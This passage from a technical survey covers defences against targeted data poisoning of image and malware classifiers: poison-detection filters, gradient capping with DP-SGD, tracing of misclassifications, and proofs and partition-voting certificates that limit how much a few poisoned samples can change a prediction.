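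| Poison images | False alarms | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 14 | 500 | 3% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 495 | 48% |

The last row is close to SAGE's results, which came from data with 500 poison images. SAGE wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 1.02% of the clean images. If its detection and false-flag rates stayed the same with 16 poison images, it would correctly flag 15 or 16 of them and wrongly flag between 275 and 510 clean images.

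A defender could not detect the attack from the number of flags. A clean training set would produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of 22 if the errors are independent, so 14 more would be within normal variation. Asking people to check the flagged images won't help much either if they miss most of the poison.

If more data is easy to get, the engineers can discard everything the filter flags. This removes 1% of the training set and leaves one or two poison images on average. But false alarms may not be spread evenly. Unusual clean samples resemble poison more than typical ones do, and they may be the only examples of a rare malware family or a small group of people. Han and colleagues found that SAGE removed about 180–220 clean images when the verified clean images included the same number from every class, compared with 1,500–2,200 when they were chosen without regard to class.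 Their counts for the main experiments imply 350–510 for the same attacks, which is still far below the second range. Before deleting anything, the engineers should count the flags in each class and subgroup.

### Training that limits the influence of a few samples

A defence doesn't have to find the poison if it can keep a few samples from having much effect. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poison samples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones and to pull the parameters in a different direction. They tested DP-SGD, a training method that other researchers designed to protect the privacy of training data. For a batch of $m$ samples with gradients $g_i$, each training step uses

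$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right\}+\text{noise}\right).$$

The constant $C$ caps the size of every gradient, and random noise hides small consistent differences between them. If a poison sample's gradient is seven times as large as a typical clean one, capping it at the clean size reduces its influence from that of seven clean samples to that of one. An attacker can make up for this by using seven poison samples.

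Hong and colleagues retrained models on data poisoned by feature collision, first with one poison sample per attack and then with several. Accuracy loss is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses.

| Model and attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, DP-SGD | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records, one poison sample, cap only | 47% | 9% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, one poison sample, cap only | 50% | 21% | 48% |
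| CIFAR-10, one poison sample, cap and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Purchase records, several, cap only | 100% | At least 95% | About 1% |
| Purchase records, several, cap and noise | 100% | 7% | 75% |

In the fourth row, the tightest cap raised the average number of poison samples needed from about one to more than five, but the attacks still worked. Only heavy noise stopped them, and it made the classifier useless. The attacker in these tests adapted only weakly, by adding more poison samples. Yang and colleagues describe gradient matching as effective against differentially private training, which includes DP-SGD.

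With data augmentation, such as routine random crops and flips, the network rarely trains on the attacker's exact pixels. Mild augmentation has little effect on accuracy, but it works mainly against attackers who don't plan for it, as tests of gradient matching showed. Yang and colleagues list strong augmentation among the defences that often reduce accuracy and that attackers can adapt to.

Adversarial training is an option with a larger downside. Engineers train the feature extractor on images altered to increase its error, which makes its features less sensitive to small changes. In Peri and colleagues' tests, this stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks but lowered accuracy from about 94% to 85%. The lost accuracy is easier to justify if the classifier also needs protection from evasion.

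### Tracing a known misclassification

Once the engineers know which input was misclassified, they can search more narrowly than a filter does, because only the training samples that affect that input matter. tRONI takes this approach, but in the tests it fixed at most 40% of attacks. It is also slow, since testing 85,000 apps on ten subsets each would mean training 850,000 small classifiers for every threshold.

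Testing samples in groups avoids tRONI's main weakness, since a group can change the prediction even if no member can do so alone. The engineers could remove everything from one source or one week, retrain, and check whether the target is classified correctly again. They should repeat this with several random seeds and also remove random groups of the same size, because retraining alone sometimes changes the prediction. If the attacker used many accounts, the poison samples may not share a source, but they may still share features or dates. These tests require the pipeline to record where each sample came from and when it arrived.

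With a linear classifier, the engineers can search more directly by comparing the weights of the target's features before and after the period in question, then listing the samples of the desired class that contain the features whose weights changed most. If several of the features that StingRay copies into its poison apps are rare, a few dozen recent apps that each contain some of them would stand out, even though each app looks harmless. Innocent apps built from the same code library could produce the same pattern, so the engineers should retrain without the suspects before concluding that the apps are poison.

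Tracing the poison samples starts only after someone notices the error. A developer whose harmless app is blocked will complain, but a malware author won't report that their app got through.

### Small, large and frequently retrained models

If a small model trains in seconds, engineers can retrain it hundreds of times. It is sensible for them to routinely retrain it without certain groups of samples and check its answers on important inputs. After an incident, tRONI can help identify suspicious samples. Engineers should not delete flagged samples automatically, because small data sets often have few examples of the class that matters most. Using features that outsiders cannot change may protect such a model better than any of these filters.

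Retraining once per sample is impractical for a large network, so engineers have to choose between a single pass over learned features and a filter that runs during training. Deep k-NN needs no verified examples and is a reasonable first filter for transfer learning. SAGE is the better choice if the engineers already have verified poison from an earlier attack, and on one GPU it checked 50,000 images in four minutes after half an hour of preparation. They should first test either filter on a private copy of the training data that they have poisoned themselves, using random removal as a control and including an attack designed to get past the filter. These tests would not prove a limit on what an attacker could do, as certified defences aim to.

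A model that engineers retrain every week is easier to defend because its samples are dated and each new version can be compared with the last. The engineers can hold new samples back for a few weeks, have the oracle relabel them, and compare the old and new versions on a fixed list of important inputs before releasing the update. Micromodels suits this pipeline if attacks are short, but a patient attacker can spread the poison over months. Capping gradients during retraining adds some protection against very small attacks. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, a cap with a little noise, applied only during retraining, reduced the success rate of a single poison sample from 47% to 18%, but attackers with several samples still succeeded 62% of the time. Repeated filtering can also harm the model, because a filter that wrongly discards 1% of each week's samples may discard the same unusual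 kind every week, gradually depriving the model of those examples.

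## What can be proved about exposure and damage

A filter that stops every attack in a test may still miss a new one. A proof covers every attack within stated limits, including those not yet invented, but it depends on assumptions about the data, the learning algorithm or the number of poison samples.

### The attackable rate

Blum and colleagues ask what share of all instances a clean-label attacker could choose as a target and succeed. They keep their strict definition of a clean label and their assumption that the true rule, written $c$ here, is one the learner can choose. The attacker knows the training set $S^*$, the algorithm $A$, the true rule and the target, and may add any number of samples. For an algorithm without randomness, the attackable rate is

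$$\mathrm{atk}(A,S^*)=\Pr_{x}\bigl[\text{some correctly labelled set } P \text{ gives } A(S^*\cup P)(x)\neq c(x)\bigr].$$

This rate is at least the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can choose to add nothing, and it can be much higher, because the attacker may use a different set $P$ for each target.

The total error of any one trained classifier is much easier to limit. The limit depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. This dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label one interval on a line positive and everything else negative can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points in a row positive, negative, positive, so their VC dimension is 2.

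If a learner always picks a rule that fits all its training data, its error is of order $d/m$ after $m$ clean samples, up to logarithmic factors. Correctly labelled poison does not weaken this bound, because the original $m$ samples are still in the training set. Any rule that fits the poisoned set also fits those samples, and the bound holds for every rule that fits them. The attacker can influence which of these rules the learner picks, but all of them have low total error.

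### Every point exposed, little damage each time

Blum and colleagues use intervals on $[0,1]$ to show how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose the true rule labels everything negative, test instances are spread evenly, and the training set has four negative points at 0.15, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose also that the learner labels as positive the longest interval that contains no negative training point. On clean data it picks the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is wrong on 30% of test instances.

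An attacker who wants an error at 0.45 must make the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 the longest. Eight correctly labelled negative points are enough to cut every other gap into pieces shorter than 0.1. The learner then labels the target positive, but its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, a PDR of 1.29, so engineers who watched only accuracy would see an improvement.

The same method works for any point not already in the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%. But each attack affects only one gap, and adding points cannot make a gap longer. With 1,000 random training points, the longest gap covers about 0.75% of the line on average, so a typical attack leaves the classifier more than 99% accurate.

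A second learner returns the shortest interval that contains all the positive training points, or no interval if there are none. If the true rule is negative everywhere, correctly labelled poison is also negative, and the learner still returns no interval. If there is a true positive interval, the learner errs only in the strips at that interval's two ends, and extra positive samples can only narrow those strips. The attacker therefore cannot cause new errors, so the attackable rate equals the error rate. The two learners differ only in which rule they select from those that fit the training data perfectly.

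The second learner labels an instance positive only if every rule that fits the training data does so. This strategy also works for other sets of rules, provided that the overlap of any two positive regions is the positive region of some rule in the set. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. For boxes in ten dimensions, Blum and colleagues' formula implies that about 48,600 samples are enough to keep the attackable rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee fails if the true positive region is not a box.

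### Linear classifiers

Blum and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with two or more features, there is some data on which no algorithm can bring the attackable rate close to zero, however many samples it has.

The proof is easiest to picture with three features. The true boundary cuts through a sphere, forming a circle. All the training samples lie on this circle and are positive. The attacker draws a mirror-image circle that touches the first only at the target, and adds as many points from it as there are training samples. The true rule labels these points negative. The learner now has two equal circles, one positive and one negative, and can't tell which is real, so it can only guess the target's label. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the attacker can add just as many points from the false circle.

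The construction needs data right on the boundary. If the real data keep a distance from it (a margin), linear classifiers become robustly learnable. One learner covers the space with small balls and gives each instance the label of a training sample in the same ball. With data inside a ball of radius 1 and a gap of 1/8 between the classes, the formula for the number of small balls allows for 256 in two dimensions and about 1.1 trillion in ten. The published radius keeps real samples of the two classes in separate balls, but poison close to the boundary could still share a ball with real samples of the other class. Halving the radius prevents this but requires even more balls. No algorithm avoids exponential growth with the number of features.

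A linear SVM such as Drebin's can be exposed to a single correctly labelled sample even when a margin separates the classes. An SVM puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples of both classes. In Blum and colleagues' example, positive samples are rare and widely scattered, and the attacker places one negative sample closer to the target than any positive sample is. Keeping the attackable rate below 1% on such data requires at least 2,900 samples with 1,280 features and at least 63 million with 2,560. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't establish how often real data resemble them.

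### Limits on the number of poison samples

A stronger guarantee is possible if the attacker can add at most $k$ samples. Blum and colleagues split the training set at random into $10k+1$ parts, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. For $k=10$ there are 101 classifiers, and a wrong answer needs 51 wrong votes. The attacker can poison at most ten parts, so at least 41 of the wrong votes must come from classifiers trained on clean data. If classifiers trained on clean data are wrong on 1% of instances on average, at most about 2.5% of instances can have 41 or more of them wrong.

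To bring the attackable rate down to $\varepsilon$, this method needs about $dk/\varepsilon$ samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With $d=20$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, $dk/\varepsilon$ is 20,000. For some sets of rules, any algorithm needs roughly $dk/\varepsilon$ samples. The method works equally well if the poison has wrong labels, and Blum and colleagues conclude that clean labels don't make the problem fundamentally easier in the worst case when the budget is limited. A label oracle may still help with particular algorithms or kinds of data.

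*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies a stronger attacker, who can replace up to $b$ of the $m$ training samples with anything, including mislabeled samples. If $b/m$ tends to zero as $m$ grows, any set of rules that is learnable without an attack remains learnable. The proof again uses voting, and its simplest version splits the training set into $\sqrt{bm}$ parts. With a million samples and 100 replacements, there are 10,000 parts of 100 samples each, and the attacker can alter at most 1% of the parts.

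The result reverses if the attacker can replace a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues construct data on which a linear learner would become almost perfect without the attack but fails on nearly every target with it. The attacker flips the labels in a small region around the target and in a matching region opposite it, so that a tilted boundary fits the altered data.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, seem to contradict this. They prove that if the attacker replaces a share $\eta$ of the samples, the best achievable error is of order $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. With $d = 3$ and 0.1% of the samples replaced, that is a constant times 0.3%, far from total failure.

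The two results are compatible because they concern different learners. Gao and colleagues' learner must become almost perfect when there is no attack, so it has to learn small genuine exceptions, and it then learns the attacker's false ones too. A learner that achieves Hanneke and colleagues' rate ignores patterns supported by so few samples. A malware detector protected in this way would therefore miss real families about the same size as the attack.

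### Certificates from a vote

The results so far concern whole populations of instances. A certificate applies to one instance and gives the number of training samples an attacker would have to add or remove to change the prediction on it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such certificates by having several models vote on the prediction. A hash of each sample's content assigns the sample to one of several parts, and a separate model is trained on each part. Since an added sample enters only one part, $k$ poison samples can change at most $k$ votes.

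Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $n_2$ the number for a rival. Each changed vote can narrow the gap by two, so the prediction cannot switch to that rival if the number of poison samples is at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the certificate is the smallest of these values.

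Suppose 62 of 100 models classify an app as malicious, 38 classify it as benign, and ties count as benign. The certificate is 11 poison samples, because 11 could at worst reduce the vote to 51 to 49, and a twelfth could produce a tie. If the attacker replaces samples instead of adding them, the certificate drops to five, because each replacement removes a sample from one part of the training data and adds one to another, which can change two votes.

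The guarantee holds for any labels, any alteration and any amount of attacker knowledge, whereas the budget threshold that Xu and colleagues use applies to only one set of parameters. The certificate also covers the removal of samples. If the engineers believe that at most 11 samples in their current training set are poison, they know that removing those samples would not change the answer.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) distinguishes certificates of stability from certificates of correctness. A certificate of stability does not guarantee that the prediction is right. For example, a detector that calls every app benign is perfectly stable, but it misses all malware. The paper's learners guarantee a correct prediction if the poison stays below a stated share of the training data and the true rule belongs to a known set.

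The guarantee also fails if the models share anything the attacker can influence. If they all use a feature extractor trained on the full, possibly poisoned data, one sample could change every vote. The engineers would have to train the extractor on data that no outsider could influence.

### What certificates achieve in practice

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Nine is fewer than the 16 poison images that successful StingRay attacks used on average, or the 500 used in tests of gradient matching. A certificate of nine covers attacks with one or five poison images, such as those on transfer learning, if the feature extractor is clean.

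More parts allow larger certificates but leave less data for each model. For Drebin's 85,148 training apps, even a unanimous vote would require the following:

| Poison apps to withstand | Parts needed | Apps per part | Malicious apps per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (median for successful attacks) | 101 | 843 | about 38 |
| 77 (mean) | 155 | 549 | about 25 |
| 425 (full budget) | 851 | 100 | 4 or 5 |

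A model trained on only four or five malicious apps will rarely be reliable, so unanimous votes would be uncommon in the last row. Even with 101 parts, a web address found in 20 malicious apps would be missing from at least 81 of the parts.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the training subsets overlap, so that each model sees more data. This raised the share of certified images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a traffic-sign dataset. There may not be much more to gain. If about $n$ clean samples are enough to learn the right answer, a training set of $N$ samples provides $N/n$ useful votes, and voting can withstand on the order of $N/n$ poisoned samples. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can do better by more than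 a constant factor, but this is unproven.

The usual certificate assumes that one poison sample is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) can give a larger certificate by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner, so an attacker has to change four models' votes. The usual certificate is three changed labels. If changing each vote takes at least 20 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 80, and the certificate rises to 79.

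On CIFAR-10, a method that uses an exact calculation and divides the data into ten parts certified up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median test image than the usual method with 1,000 parts. This weakens the case for dividing data very finely. But the exact calculation treats the models as infinitely wide networks. It also covers only changed labels, so these certificates don't apply to a clean-label attacker, who adds or alters samples.

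Other recent certificates differ in computing time and in the strength of their guarantees. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far poisoned data could move a model's parameters during training. In a test on MNIST with changed labels, this method took a few seconds and partition voting took about 20 hours, but voting gave stronger guarantees in every scenario. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from DP-SGD, a training method that caps gradients and adds noise, and certifies higher accuracy than an earlier analysis of the same method.

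Small or sparse data sets remain difficult. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks of linked records, where labels and links are so scarce that the data can be split into only about ten parts when both may be poisoned. With so few parts, hardly any predictions could be certified against even one poisoned label or link.

Voting may protect a classifier against many more poisoned samples than its certificate covers. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), an ensemble with 15 parts kept targeted misclassification below 1% when up to 15% of the samples were poisoned, although a certificate based on 15 votes can cover at most seven poisoned samples. When 40% of the samples were poisoned, misclassification reached 28%. The low rates are for the attack used in that test, and a different attack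 could succeed more often.

### When the learner may decline to answer

Blum and colleagues left open whether letting a classifier abstain helps. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a learner that receives instances one at a time and learns each true label afterwards. An attacker may insert any number of correctly labelled instances. The learner is penalized for wrong predictions and for abstaining on genuine instances, but not for abstaining on the attacker's instances.

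If the learner knows how genuine instances are distributed, its total error over $T$ rounds is of order $d^2\log T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that without this knowledge the total error can be of order $\sqrt{T}$, even when the VC dimension is 1. With a VC dimension of 1 and a million rounds, the two figures are about 14 and 1,000, ignoring constants. For an assessor, this gap is a reason to keep a collection of ordinary inputs that outsiders could not have influenced. A later paper, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), examines how far a learner can trade mistakes for abstentions.

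### How many labels hold a prediction in place

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change labels but not samples, the reverse of the clean-label case. It measures robustness by $r$, the smallest number of training labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the target the desired class. In one example, changing two of more than a thousand labels allows a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 4.

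Finding $r$ exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large data set. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds on it. They get the lower bound by dividing the data into parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. They get the upper bound by adding many copies of the target under the desired class, training a classifier and counting the original samples it gets wrong. Across 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 31% of the training labels, and the lower bound was often zero. On census data with 80,136 training samples, the lower bound averaged 87 labels and the upper bound 2,542.

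A low $r$ means that a suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training may choose a different one. On the handwritten digits, changing the labels that the tool identified gave the desired answer only 17% of the time. A high $r$ may reflect noisy data more than a secure target. If no linear classifier fits more than 70% of the training samples, $r$ is by definition at least 30% of the training set, even for a target beside the boundary. Subtracting the best ordinary classifier's errors from $r$ would give a better guide.

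The measure also applies to clean-label attacks. Suppose the true rule is linear and the learner always fits its data perfectly. If $r$ is at least 1, no linear classifier that fits the clean data gives the target the attacker's desired class, so no amount of correctly labelled poison can make the learner do so. If $r$ is zero, the classifiers that fit the clean data disagree about the target, and an attacker may be able to use poison to steer the learner towards one that gives the desired class. With many rare features, $r$ will often be zero. For example, if a malicious app contains a web address that no training app has, a linear classifier can give that address any weight without affecting its fit to the training data.

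### Why deep networks remain an open case

Most of these proofs assume that some available rule classifies every instance correctly, but real labels contain errors. Hanneke and colleagues allow for noise in their model, in which the attacker replaces samples. If the best available rule is wrong on 5% of instances, an attacker can in some cases raise the error of any learner that doesn't use randomness to at least 10%. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) therefore examines what learners can gain from using randomness.

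The bound on total error is also of little use for very flexible models. A linear classifier on Drebin's 545,333 features has a VC dimension of 545,334, more than six times the number of training apps, so a bound of order $d/m$ exceeds 100%. A large network that can memorise random labels for its whole training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the bound is no more useful for such a network. These models often generalise well anyway, but this theory doesn't explain why, so it can't guarantee that they will under attack. Gao and colleagues also attacked several kinds of model on real data and found that more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Two common forms of regularization did not help.

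A valid bound on total error, like a stable average, can hide serious damage to one group. A detector with an error rate of 1% on 10,000 apps may have missed all 100 members of one malware family. Partition certificates avoid this problem because each applies to a single instance. They also make no assumption about the true rule or the size of the networks. For each malware family, engineers can report how many apps the ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of poison samples. The guarantee covers only the voting ensemble, not a single network trained on all the data.
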